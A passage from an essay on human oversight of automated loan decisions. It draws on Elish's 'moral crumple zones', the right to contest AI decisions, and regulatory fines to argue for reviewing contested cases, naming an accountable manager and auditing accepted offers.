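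Green's account of human limits doesn't fit every loan decision, though. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment, evaluators with rich information improved on an accurate algorithm. Green's remedy allows for such cases, since a lender could keep human approval where tests showed that reviewers helped. The lender would need a substitute for the public vote, and the obvious candidates are its board and its supervisor.

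Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that an open valve was closed.

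If the electrician's loan failed, the lender's log would show who approved it, but probably not who designed the merge rule or set the quota of 2,000 offers. Regulators haven't always penalized only the person closest to the decision. UK regulators fined Citigroup over the $444 billion order, and FinCEN fined a senior executive at U.S. Bank. But public penalties don't show whom firms discipline or dismiss, so these cases are only a partial answer to Elish.

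### Someone has to answer for the decision

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A customer who has lost a loan or access to an account needs someone who can hear her objection and change the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argue for a legal right to contest such decisions. A firm also needs a person who is accountable for what the software does. Addleshaw Goddard points out that firms can't delegate regulatory responsibility to technology, and that named individuals at UK payment firms must have adequate control over the systems they are responsible for.

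The reply is sound, but it supports human review of contested decisions rather than approval of every case. The reviewer would still need authority, the full file and time, but only for the contested cases. If the lender refused 500 applicants a day and 2% of them contested the decision, ten reviews of 20 minutes each would take about 14% of the team's time. Customers who object would also supply information that the pipeline lacked. If the second record in the electrician's file had contained a stranger's debts instead of a salary, he would have known at once that they weren't his.

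Responsibility for the whole system belongs with a manager who controls the staffing, the limits and the escalation rule. Holding the 43-second reviewer responsible would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because she can't refuse the quota or fix the merge rule. A named manager can do both, and so has a reason to check whether the approval step works.

Contesting a decision helps only customers who know that something is wrong, and the electrician would probably never learn that a bad record had raised his rate. So the lender would still have to audit accepted offers.
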